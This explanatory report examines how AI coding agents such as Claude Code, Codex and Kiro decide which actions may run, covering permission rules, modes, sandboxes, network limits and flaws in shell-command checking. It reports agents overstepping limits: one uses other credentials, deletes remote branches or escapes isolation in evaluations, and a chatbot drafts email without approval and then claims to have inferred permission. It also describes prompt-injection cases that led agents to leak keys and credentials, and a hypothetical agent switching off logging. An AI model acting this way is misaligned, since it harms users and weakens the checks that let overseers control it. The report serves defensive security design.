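# Authorisation and permission design in AI coding agents

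## The path of a proposed action through a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It opens a project's files, changes them, runs programs and reads their output, whereas a chat model answers with text that a person then has to act on. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI. Developers run these agents on machines that also hold passwords, customer data and connections to live systems, so there has to be a way to decide which actions may go ahead. Vendors have built this from written rules, limits in the operating system, questions to the user and, lately, a second model that answers those questions in the user's place.

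### The loop and the harness

The model only produces text, so it cannot access files directly. Its text may include a tool call, a structured request for one action such as reading a file or running a command. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, receives the request and either carries it out or refuses. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

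*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One request can take hundreds of rounds. Appending the output is the important step for security because it puts the contents of every file the agent opens, and the output of every command, in the same text as the user's request, and the model chooses its next action from all of it.

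An agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's own account, and the operating system treats it like any other program the developer starts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. This includes using build tools, package managers and system utilities, and in practice also any login saved on the machine. Agents have this access mostly because it makes them more useful. It is hard to predict which of a developer's tools a bug fix will need, so an agent confined to a short list would keep getting stuck.

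### A failing test, then a push

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the login code and push the change. A test is a small program that checks whether other code works correctly. Pushing sends saved changes to the team's shared copy of the project, usually on a server such as GitHub's. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the first half of this job. The model requests a run of the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the login file and the matching test file, edits the login file and runs the tests again, and they pass. In Anthropic's example the agent then stops with a short message, but here it still has to push the change.

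Each of these tool calls goes through a series of checkpoints. The table lists them in the order Anthropic documents for Claude Code, with the sandbox at the end. The sandbox is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces, and it comes last because it acts on a command that is already running.

| Checkpoint | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Runs a custom script that can refuse the call | Whoever installed the script |
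| Deny rules | Block any call that matches, in every mode | User, project or organisation, through settings |
| Ask rules | Send a matching call to a person | The same |
| Permission mode | Sets the general treatment: ask, accept file edits, use an automatic reviewer, or approve nearly everything | The user; an organisation can switch some modes off |
| Allow rules | Let a matching call run without a question | User, project or organisation, including earlier "don't ask again" answers |
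| Approval | Settles whatever is left | The user, or a developer's own code in products built on Claude Code |
| Sandbox, if switched on | Refuses file or network access outside set limits | User or organisation sets it; the operating system enforces it |

The model controls none of these. Anthropic states that the harness enforces permission rules and that text in a prompt or a project's instruction file only affects what the model attempts. Because settings are stored in files and agents edit files, Claude Code gives some paths extra protection.

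The agent can read the two files inside the project without approval, but in Manual mode it needs the developer's approval to run the tests. A prompt shows the command and a one-line description, and the developer can allow the command once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, switch to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a separate model call approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits inside the project skip this review because the developer can inspect them afterwards through version control.

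The push changes something on a shared server. Claude Code takes snapshots that let a user undo file edits, but these do not cover remote systems. According to Anthropic's auto mode post, the reviewer's default policy allows pushes to the branch (the separate line of changes) that the session is working on but blocks pushes straight to the main branch. So when a user says "push the change", the reviewer may approve or block the push depending on which branch the agent pushes to.

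When Anthropic wrote that post, Claude Code asked the user for permission by default. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so for many developers who never changed a setting, a model now makes permission decisions they used to make themselves in a dialog.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a different arrangement in Codex, where the sandbox sets the technical boundary and a separate approval policy decides when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Under the usual settings for local work, Codex edits project files and runs the tests inside the sandbox without asking for approval. The push needs the network, which the sandbox blocks unless the user has opened it, so Codex asks the user by default, or Codex's Auto-review if the user has chosen that. OpenAI notes that actions already allowed inside the sandbox get no extra review, so if the boundary is too wide,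 Codex can do more and also asks less often. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers Codex's own command tool but not tools that the user connects through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to attach outside services), which have to supply their own safeguards.

The model receives the outcome of the checkpoints as text. If the push succeeds, the harness adds the server's reply to the prompt. If a rule or a reviewer blocks it, the harness returns a rejection as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. In Manual mode, however, a plain "No" from the user stops the turn. In auto mode, the rejection includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

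### Authorised, permitted, reachable

What the developer authorised, what the software permits and what the agent can reach all differ in this job. The developer authorised one fix and one push, presumably to the branch they were working on. The software may permit far more. If the developer once saved an allow rule for every command of Git, the version-control program, then in Manual mode the harness will also allow a push that overwrites a colleague's work. The agent can reach still more, since the login saved on the machine may give it access to every project the developer can write to.

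*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, teaches that every permission system determines two things: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Both are useful to settle when setting up a laptop, but neither establishes what the user meant, which exists only in the user's English request and in whatever they took for granted while typing it.

The distinction is older than agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called an act unauthorised if it went against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and they treated the machine's constraints separately. On the shared computers they had in mind, an owner who wanted to let a colleague read a file added the colleague to an access list, so the setting matched the owner's wish. When a user asks a coding agent to push a change, the request does not update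 any permission setting.

Mismatches between what the user authorised, what the software permits and what the agent can do cause different kinds of damage. If the software permits less than the user authorised, the agent stalls and the user loses time. If the software appears to forbid something the agent can still do, the user has a false sense of safety. Anthropic warns that a rule against editing a folder stops Claude's file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. The most damaging mismatch occurs when the software permits an action that nobody authorised. One case in the auto mode post, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, began with a request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only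 the copies on their own machine.

Software can also infer that a user has authorised an action and permit it on that basis. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

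### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's auto mode post sorts dangerous actions by what went wrong in the agent, and gives four causes.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve to reach it. If the push fails because a login has expired, an overeager agent searches the machine for another credential and uses it. Anthropic says this is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

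An honest mistake is an error about the facts. For example, the agent deletes a colleague's branch because it mistook the branch for one it had created.

Prompt injection is text planted where the agent will read it, to steer the agent away from its user's instructions. For example, a stranger might hide a sentence in a free software library's documentation that asks any AI reading it for the project's passwords. The developer never sees the sentence, but the agent reads it while looking into the failing test and may act on it.

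The last case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. For example, a hypothetical agent that prefers to work unobserved might switch off the logging while it repairs the test. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it.

These categories are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted branches on a server after misreading an instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake, but the company classifies it as overeagerness. Misalignment can be hard to identify too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts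 AI models. The paper presents this as a case of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them. The four labels do not settle whether the agents had a goal of their own or pursued the one they were given too aggressively.

The cause may not matter to how the harness responds. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise argues that the prohibition should hold whatever the cause. The cause matters more when judging how far to trust a particular checkpoint. Anthropic, for example, tuned its reviewer on overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

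### Least privilege, complete mediation and safe defaults

Most of the terms used to judge these designs come from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, which lists eight principles for protection mechanisms. Three of these principles come up very often with agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs and users that could have caused it. An agent that starts with all its user's access violates this principle, and sandboxes and narrow permission rules remove some of that access.

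Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder warn designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, which is what a "don't ask again" button does. Rules on tool calls don't provide complete mediation by themselves, because the harness checks the command that starts a program but not what the program does next. A sandbox restricts the program's later actions.

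Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it. The argument for this is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If somebody leaves an entry off an allowlist, the system refuses something legitimate and a user complains, but if somebody leaves an entry off a denylist, the system lets something through and quite possibly nobody notices. A missing rule can go unnoticed in the same way when an agent may do anything except what its deny rules match.

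*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, applies the principles of least privilege and complete mediation to agents with little change. These principles do not cover everything, because a check on whether an agent may read a file does not control where the contents go afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents. It classifies six as breaches of least privilege, three as breaches of complete mediation, and all eleven as involving information flowing somewhere it should not have. In one of them, hidden text in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through a command that the harness wrongly allowed without approval.

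### The confused deputy

The other old idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy describes an incident from his time at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. It involved a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes into. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

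The compiler used its own right to access the billing file on behalf of a user who had no such right. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which one it was using at a given moment. Adding checks did not help much, because each new rule broke some legitimate program or opened another security hole. His last written version of the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. He proposed using capabilities instead, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would pass the compiler a token for the output file along with the request. Since the user never had a token for the billing records, they could not trick the compiler into using one.

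A coding agent under prompt injection is in much the same position. It holds the developer's authority, and a stranger's text directs how it uses that authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C applies Hardy's term to this case and argues that it is worse because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts what text comes next. Hardy's compiler used separate code for statistics and debugging notes, so engineers could attach the right token to each, but a model has no such separation. David C advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, mainly with ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and to abandon the use if the remaining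 risk is too high.

### Where the comparison with ordinary programs breaks down

Limiting permissions to those "necessary to complete the job" requires somebody to know what the job involves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, where a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks the permissions those tasks need and shows them to the user. An agent has no such developer. A user describes the task in a sentence, and what it requires becomes clear only during the work. For example, the login test may fail because of an outdated library, and the job then includes a download that no one anticipated when the user submitted the request.

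Permissions that are each sensible can also be unsafe in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes this its main objection to least privilege for agents, because agents can chain actions across systems in ways that reviewing permissions one at a time does not capture. For example, an agent may need to read a settings file that contains a password, and it may need to push to a public project. Both permissions are ordinary, but an agent that has them can publish the password by copying it from the file into what it pushes.

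The hardest difference is that an agent is supposed to follow some of the instructions it reads. A project's documentation explains how to run its tests, and an agent would work poorly if it ignored those instructions because they did not come from the user. So a harness cannot simply limit the agent to the user's instructions. David C relays a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule is attractively simple for a program that sorts email, but severe for a coding agent. Strangers wrote half of what a coding agent reads on a normal day, so it would lose permission to push code almost as soon as it opened a third-party library.

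As the work proceeds, a person or a program still has to decide what the job requires. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. The proposals variously aim to require little effort from the user, define policies precisely, and enforce them without depending on a model's judgment, but none fully achieves all three. The commercial agents they tried mostly relied on frequent questions to the user or on an automatic reviewer that the user had little control over.

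## Permission rules and modes

A developer can answer many permission questions in advance by writing permission rules in a settings file. In Claude Code, each rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern that limits the rule to certain commands, files or websites. Depending on the rule, Claude Code allows a matching action, asks the user about it or denies it. If a deny rule has no pattern, Claude Code removes the whole tool from what the model sees, so the model never tries to use it.

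### Which rule wins

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If an organisation denies all commands in Amazon's cloud tool and a developer allows the command that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to run it. Anyone checking a policy can therefore stop at the first deny rule that matches. The drawback is that users can't write "never push, except to my own branch" as a deny rule with an exception. File rules allow limited exceptions, since a deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files from deny rules listed earlier in the same settings file.

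Hooks run before the permission checks. A hook's refusal overrides an allow rule, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Hooks are useful where pattern matching is too crude, because a script can inspect the whole command. One setup Anthropic suggests is to allow all shell commands and have a hook reject a chosen few. This is convenient, but it is the allow-by-default design that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

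Claude Code checks the permission mode after the ask rules and, in most modes, before the allow rules. In bypass mode, it approves nearly every call that reaches the mode check, so the allow list no longer matters. Anthropic warns developers that if they list only the file-reading tool as allowed and then turn on bypass mode, the agent can still edit files and run commands. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the allow rules before it calls the automatic reviewer. An allow rule can therefore let an action skip review, so auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on.

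Claude Code's permission rules can come from an organisation's managed settings, the project's shared file, the developer's own files or the command line. For a setting with a single value, such as the starting mode, managed settings outrank the project's file, which outranks the user's. The ranking matters less for rules, because a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. A developer can therefore tighten the organisation's policy but not loosen it. An organisation can also set Claude Code to ignore every permission rule except its own. Allow rules in a project's shared file take effect only after the user trusts the folder, while its deny and ask rules apply at once.

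When a developer answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves a rule in a local settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in the same project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

The principle that a deny rule always wins has one exception. Claude Code supports mods, which are add-ons that can intercept a permission check after the hooks have run. On a machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Deny rules still win between settings files, but a user who installs a mod also has to trust its code.

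### Three actions under a small policy

Take the earlier job of repairing a login test and pushing the change, and give the project three rules. The first allows the exact command that runs the tests. The second asks before any command that begins with "git push". The third denies reading the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. This is how Claude Code responds in four of its modes:

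| Action | Manual | Auto | Don't ask | Bypass permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests (allow rule) | Runs them | Runs them without review | Runs them | Runs them |
| Push the branch (ask rule) | Asks | Asks | Refuses | Asks |
| Read the secrets file (deny rule) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

When the agent runs the tests, Claude Code finds no matching deny or ask rule, reaches the allow rule and runs the command. If the agent changes to a subfolder and runs the tests on the same line, Claude Code checks the two commands separately, treats the folder change as harmless and runs the line. If the agent adds a command that uploads the results, no rule covers that command, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks the developer before running any of the line. The allow rule lets the test program start, and that program then runs whatever code the project's tests contain, including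 code the agent has just written.

The ask rule adds little in Manual mode, where a push would prompt anyway, but a developer who wants to see every push in auto mode needs it. According to Anthropic, the reviewer's current defaults allow a push to any ordinary branch of the project, including the main branch. The policy in the company's original auto mode post blocked pushes to the main branch. The reviewer still checks the contents of the push.

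However, the rule matches only the command's text. Git accepts the same push in other forms, and Anthropic's documentation notes that a rule written for the usual form does not match them. An unmatched push still prompts the user in Manual mode, because no allow rule covers it, but it runs without a prompt in bypass mode, where the ask rule is the user's main protection.

The secrets file needs a deny rule because Claude Code normally reads files inside the project without asking. Even with the rule, a search of the whole folder can turn up the file's contents, and, as with edit rules, a program that opens the file itself can still read it. The test suite may well be such a program, since login code often needs the settings in .env to run. If a failing test prints one of those settings, the model receives it as ordinary test output. The first rule in this policy can therefore expose some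 of the settings that the third rule is meant to protect.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that Claude Code did not strictly enforce deny rules when the agent reached a file through a symbolic link, a shortcut that points to another file. Anthropic fixed this through automatic updates. Claude Code now checks both the link and its destination. A deny rule applies if either matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do.

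### Modes and approval policies

A mode determines what happens to calls that no rule has decided. Claude Code has six modes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the approval policies that Codex combines with its sandbox. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, gained a new option in November 2026, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes it alongside the older choices.

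| Agent | Mode or policy | What runs without asking a person | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reads in the project, read-only commands, calls that match an allow rule | Asks |
| | Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and basic file commands in the project | Asks |
| | Plan | Reading and exploring | Holds back edits until the user approves a plan |
| | Auto | Reads, project edits and whatever the reviewer approves | Blocks, then asks after repeated blocks |
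| | Don't ask | The same as Manual | Refuses |
| | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Asks about or refuses a short list of actions |
| Codex | Untrusted | File edits in the workspace and commands known to be safe reads | Asks |
| | On-request | Work inside the sandbox | Asks the user, or Auto-review if the user chose it |
| | Granular | Whatever needs no approval | Asks about chosen categories and rejects the others |
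| | Never | Whatever the sandbox permits | Carries on within the sandbox's limits |
| | Full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nothing remains |
| Kiro | Ordinary approvals | Actions that the user has pre-approved | Asks about many of them |
| | Approve for me | Also actions that a reviewing model judges routine | Blocks unsafe ones and asks when unsure |
| | Trust all tools | Every tool | Nothing remains |

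The names of permission modes are a poor guide to what they allow. Claude Code's "don't ask" is one of its stricter modes, despite sounding permissive, because it denies every action it would otherwise ask about. Anthropic recommends it for automated jobs where the owner can list in advance what the agent may do. Codex's "never" also removes human approval, but its limits come mostly from the sandbox rather than a list of rules. Someone who switches products and picks the similar-sounding setting could get quite a different policy.

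The starting permissions also differ. Codex checks whether a folder is under version control. For folders that are, OpenAI recommends the on-request policy with permission to write in the project. For other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because edits there are harder to undo.

Even when a user turns off prompts with Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules and hooks can still block a call, and ask rules still prompt the user. Claude Code also normally asks before using a connected service that an organisation has marked as needing approval. It stops deletions that it recognises as aimed at the home folder, the working folder or the root of the file system. In a terminal, it prompts the user and refuses the deletion if there is no response within two minutes. Recent versions let the user turn off this prompt too, with a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

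Bypass mode removes the extra protection on paths that hold Git's own data, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, package manager settings and Claude Code's own configuration. A change to any of these can make other software run code later or alter the agent's permissions. In the other modes, an allow rule in a settings file cannot approve such a write in advance, but bypass mode lets it proceed without approval. Anthropic tells users to reserve bypass mode for isolated machines and containers, and it lets organisations disable it.

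*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Codex has full access, the local environment enforces no rules, although OpenAI trains the model to obey its policy. This leaves only the model's own behaviour as a safeguard, and permission systems exist so that nobody has to rely on that alone.

### Why shell rules are hard to write

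When the agent uses a file tool, the harness can identify the path the tool will open. Shell commands are harder to check because the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, takes a small programming language as input. The harness has to determine what a line will do before the shell runs it.

One line can hold several commands, some nested inside others. Claude Code splits the line and requires permission for each part, and a single denied part blocks the whole line. If a developer answers "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules. A single rule for the whole line would cover only that exact combination, and the developer would soon see the same question again.

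Some programs exist only to start other programs, for instance with a time limit. Claude Code ignores wrappers on a fixed list when it matches a command against a rule, so permission to run the tests also covers running them with a time limit. The list does not include tools that run a command inside a prepared development environment. A rule that allows one of these tools with any arguments allows any command run through it, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

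Rules that limit a command's arguments are even less reliable. Suppose a developer wants to let a download program contact only GitHub. A pattern that matches the address only in a certain position fails when the agent puts an option before it or stores it in a variable. An address on GitHub may also redirect to another site. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" and suggests blocking the download programs and allowing chosen domains through the agent's own web tool, with a network sandbox where the restriction must hold.

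The biggest gap in permission rules is the interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. A rule allowing every command that begins with "python" permits nearly everything that the developer's account permits, because Python code can delete files, read saved keys and send data over the network. Allowing a shell has the same effect. OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026) describes mcp-shell, a server that runs commands for agents and advertised a secure mode with a list of permitted programs. Before version 0.6.0, the list in its default container configuration included a shell, and the server checked only the first word of a command.

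Anthropic has tried to make Claude Code ask the user in doubtful cases. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar variable, an allow rule no longer matches, but a deny rule still does. In manual mode, Claude Code asks about commands it cannot fully analyse, even if they appear only to read files, and about any command longer than 10,000 characters. A deny rule that fails to match is more serious than an allow rule that does, because the mode then determines whether the command runs, and a permissive mode will let it. Anthropic therefore says that a deny or ask rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes. That should be enough to prevent most accidents, but it gives less protection against someone who has planted instructions for the agent and can choose the form.

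Rules can also fail because their author misread the syntax, and the agent may keep working when this happens. Claude Code checks file edits only against rules for its Edit tool, so it accepts a path rule written for the Write tool but never matches it. In a user's personal settings, a path with one leading slash refers to a folder beside the settings file, so a rule meant to protect "/secrets" protects nothing in any project.

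### The rules people actually write

Permission rules involve so much detail that most developers probably don't write narrow ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had manually created an allow rule for the shell. The company says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

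The results are far from least privilege whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, which the wording leaves unclear. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of the rule-writers did, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

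Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in OpenAI's internal traffic, where "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They give no percentage. In Codex, a rule of this kind also lets the matching command run outside the sandbox. Their favourite discovery was a configuration that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with neither sandbox nor approvals. They blame frustration with constant interruptions. Ignorance of the risks seems unlikely to explain most of these rules, since the users work at the company that makes the agent. A developer whose agent runs small Python scripts all day can respond to a prompt each time or write one broad rule. Writing a narrow rule for each script is hardly practical when the agent keeps creating new ones.

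Many users skip the rules. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro's interactive command-line sessions in a one-week sample began with all tools trusted.

All three companies published these numbers while promoting an automatic reviewer, so they had a reason to make manual permissions look bad. But the figures come from settings and usage data, and they are consistent with each other. They are less informative about harm. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypass sessions ran in a container, where it tells people to use that mode. Its figures also predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default, which may have changed what people choose.

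### When the checker and the shell disagree

Even a narrow rule depends on the harness interpreting a command the same way the shell will. In October 2026, several security advisories covered failures in tools between the check and the execution. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, describes the common pattern as an agent checking something other than what runs.

Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, interpreted some commands differently from the shell, so a line that looked permitted could contain a hidden command. Mistral fixed the fault in version 2.25.4, released on 12 September, a month before the public advisory.

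Roo Code, an open-source agent, altered the text of a command before checking it against the user's list of permitted commands, but passed the original to the shell. The flaw affected users who had turned on automatic approval for commands. It is present in every version up to the last, 3.54.0, and won't be fixed because the project's repository was archived in May 2026. The software still installs and runs, so Cornelißen advises its users to move to a maintained agent.

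The third case, in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Python, fits the pattern more loosely. The SDK is a kit for building other products on Claude Code. It passed on the identifier of a saved session without checking it, and the receiving program could read the value as a startup option. This could let a command run outside the SDK's permission controls. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026) reports that only applications accepting session identifiers from untrusted sources were affected. Anthropic had fixed the fault in version 0.2.121 on 17 July, three months before the advisory. No rule for shell commands would have helped, because the problem arose as the program started.

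Claude Code had an earlier fault closer to Mistral's. GitHub's *GHSA-XQ4M-MC3C-VVG3* (2025) describes errors in the tool's analysis of shell commands, which let some commands pass as read-only when they could run other code. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get text into the agent's context. Anthropic distributed the fix through automatic updates. Such fixes correct known mismatches between the checker and the shell, but a checker that reads commands before they run has to handle all of the shell's many odd cases correctly. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the agent writes a command.

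## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs, so the limits apply even when the harness has misread the command. If the agent runs the login tests in a sandbox, the operating system gives the test program fewer rights than the developer has. When the program tries to change a file outside the project, the operating system blocks the change, regardless of how the agent wrote the command or what the model was trying to do.

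The restrictions also apply to every program that the tests start. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that each program inherits the restrictions of the one that launched it. This matters most for interpreters, which permission rules handle badly. A sandboxed Python script can contain any code, but it can use only the files and connections that the sandbox leaves open.

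Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* illustrates why a vendor would not want to rely on the model rather than on these limits. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mostly described ordinary setup work, but it also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the user wanted the action would probably have allowed it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials unreadable. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such tricks work in general.

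### Which files a command can use

Codex and Claude Code set broadly similar limits on a sandboxed command. Codex applies them by default, while a Claude Code user has to switch them on.

| | Codex (workspace-write mode) | Claude Code's shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Can read | Files almost anywhere on the computer | The same |
| Can write | The project, temporary folders and any folders the user adds | The same |
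| Read-only inside the project | Git's data folder and Codex's own settings | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, editor settings and the parts of Git's data that can run code |
| Network | Off | Open only to approved domains, with none approved at the start |
| Actions covered | Shell commands and Codex's file operations | Shell commands only |

Broad read access helps ordinary tools work, since they need libraries and settings from all over the disk, but it also lets a sandboxed command read saved passwords. Anthropic notes that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to withhold, so users must name each file or variable they want to protect.

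A user who does this can close the gap left by a permission rule on the project's .env file. The sandbox stops the test program from reading the file too, which is a problem if the tests need those settings. For some credentials, Claude Code offers masking, which gives the command a placeholder. A program outside the sandbox substitutes the real value only in requests to approved servers, so the tests can log in to a service without the real key appearing in their output. Masking a file works this way only on Linux, including Linux running inside Windows. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks the file instead.

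OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta replacement for Codex's older sandbox modes. A profile can make the project writable while denying access to every .env file inside it. A rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path, so a user can deny access to a whole documents folder but allow access to one project within it. Claude Code's sandbox treats overlapping read rules the same way, but in Claude Code's permission rules a broad denial overrides a narrow allowance.

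Claude Code and Codex keep some files inside the project read-only because the agent could use them to loosen its own limits. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could give the agent more permissions or add a hook, and hooks run outside the sandbox. Codex protects the whole Git folder, where Git stores every saved change, so committing the login fix should need approval. Claude Code protects only Git's configuration and the scripts that Git runs automatically, so a sandboxed command can commit. Codex's rule is simpler to check but will interrupt the developer more often.

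### Network access

A sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Anthropic argues that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the developer's login keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct network connection. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination's name against a list of allowed domains. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the agent lists the servers a command needs, and the automatic reviewer judges that list together with the command. Approval covers those servers for that command only. In bypass mode, commands can connect to domains outside the allowed list unless the user or organisation has locked it, so a sandboxed session can have file limits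 but very little network protection.

Codex leaves network access off by default. Turning on network access and turning on domain rules are separate steps, which makes the settings easy to misread. According to OpenAI, commands can connect to anything if the user turns on only network access. With domain rules on, Codex blocks all outside domains until the user allows some, and a domain the user blocks stays blocked even if a broader rule allows it. Codex also normally blocks connections to other services on the developer's machine and private network. Claude Code's proxy refuses domain names that resolve to the machine itself. These restrictions matter because programs that accept local connections often treat anything running on the machine as trusted, so a sandboxed command could use one of them to act on its behalf.

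Programs can bypass some apparent network limits by ignoring them. OpenAI's first Windows prototype set environment variables that pointed common tools at a dead address. This would block Git and most package installers, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says plenty of well-meaning software would have bypassed it too. OpenAI replaced it with a design that runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the Windows firewall to block all outgoing traffic from one of them. The separate accounts were necessary because the firewall could not otherwise tell the agent's copy of Python from the developer's.

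Even when properly enforced, domain rules do little to control what an agent does at the domains they allow. Claude Code's proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data out. The company learned about this problem when an outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, upload a user's files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The network limits allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", since the agent gains every function the domain offers. A review of allowed domains therefore needs to cover what an agent could do at each one, as well as whether the domain is trustworthy.

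### How an action leaves the sandbox

Codex has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Workspace-write mode also lets it edit the project and run routine commands. Full access removes the sandbox. When a task needs more than the first two modes allow, the approval policy determines whether Codex asks for approval or continues within the limits.

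Claude Code lets the agent try a command in the sandbox first. If the sandbox blocks it, the agent sees the error and may ask to run it again without the sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the automatic reviewer decides. Claude Code refuses the retry in "don't ask" mode and runs it without a prompt in bypass mode.

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. This makes the broad interpreter rules that many users write more dangerous than they look. A developer who allows every Python command also allows any of them to be retried outside the sandbox, probably without meaning to. Users can add a rule that requires a prompt for every such retry, or turn retries off with strict sandbox mode.

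The sandbox can also reduce how much the developer sees. In its auto-allow setting, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, even in Manual mode. A shell command can therefore change a project file without a prompt, even though the same change made with the agent's editing tool would need one. An ask rule for pushes still applies, so the developer in the earlier example would be asked to approve the push but not the edits.

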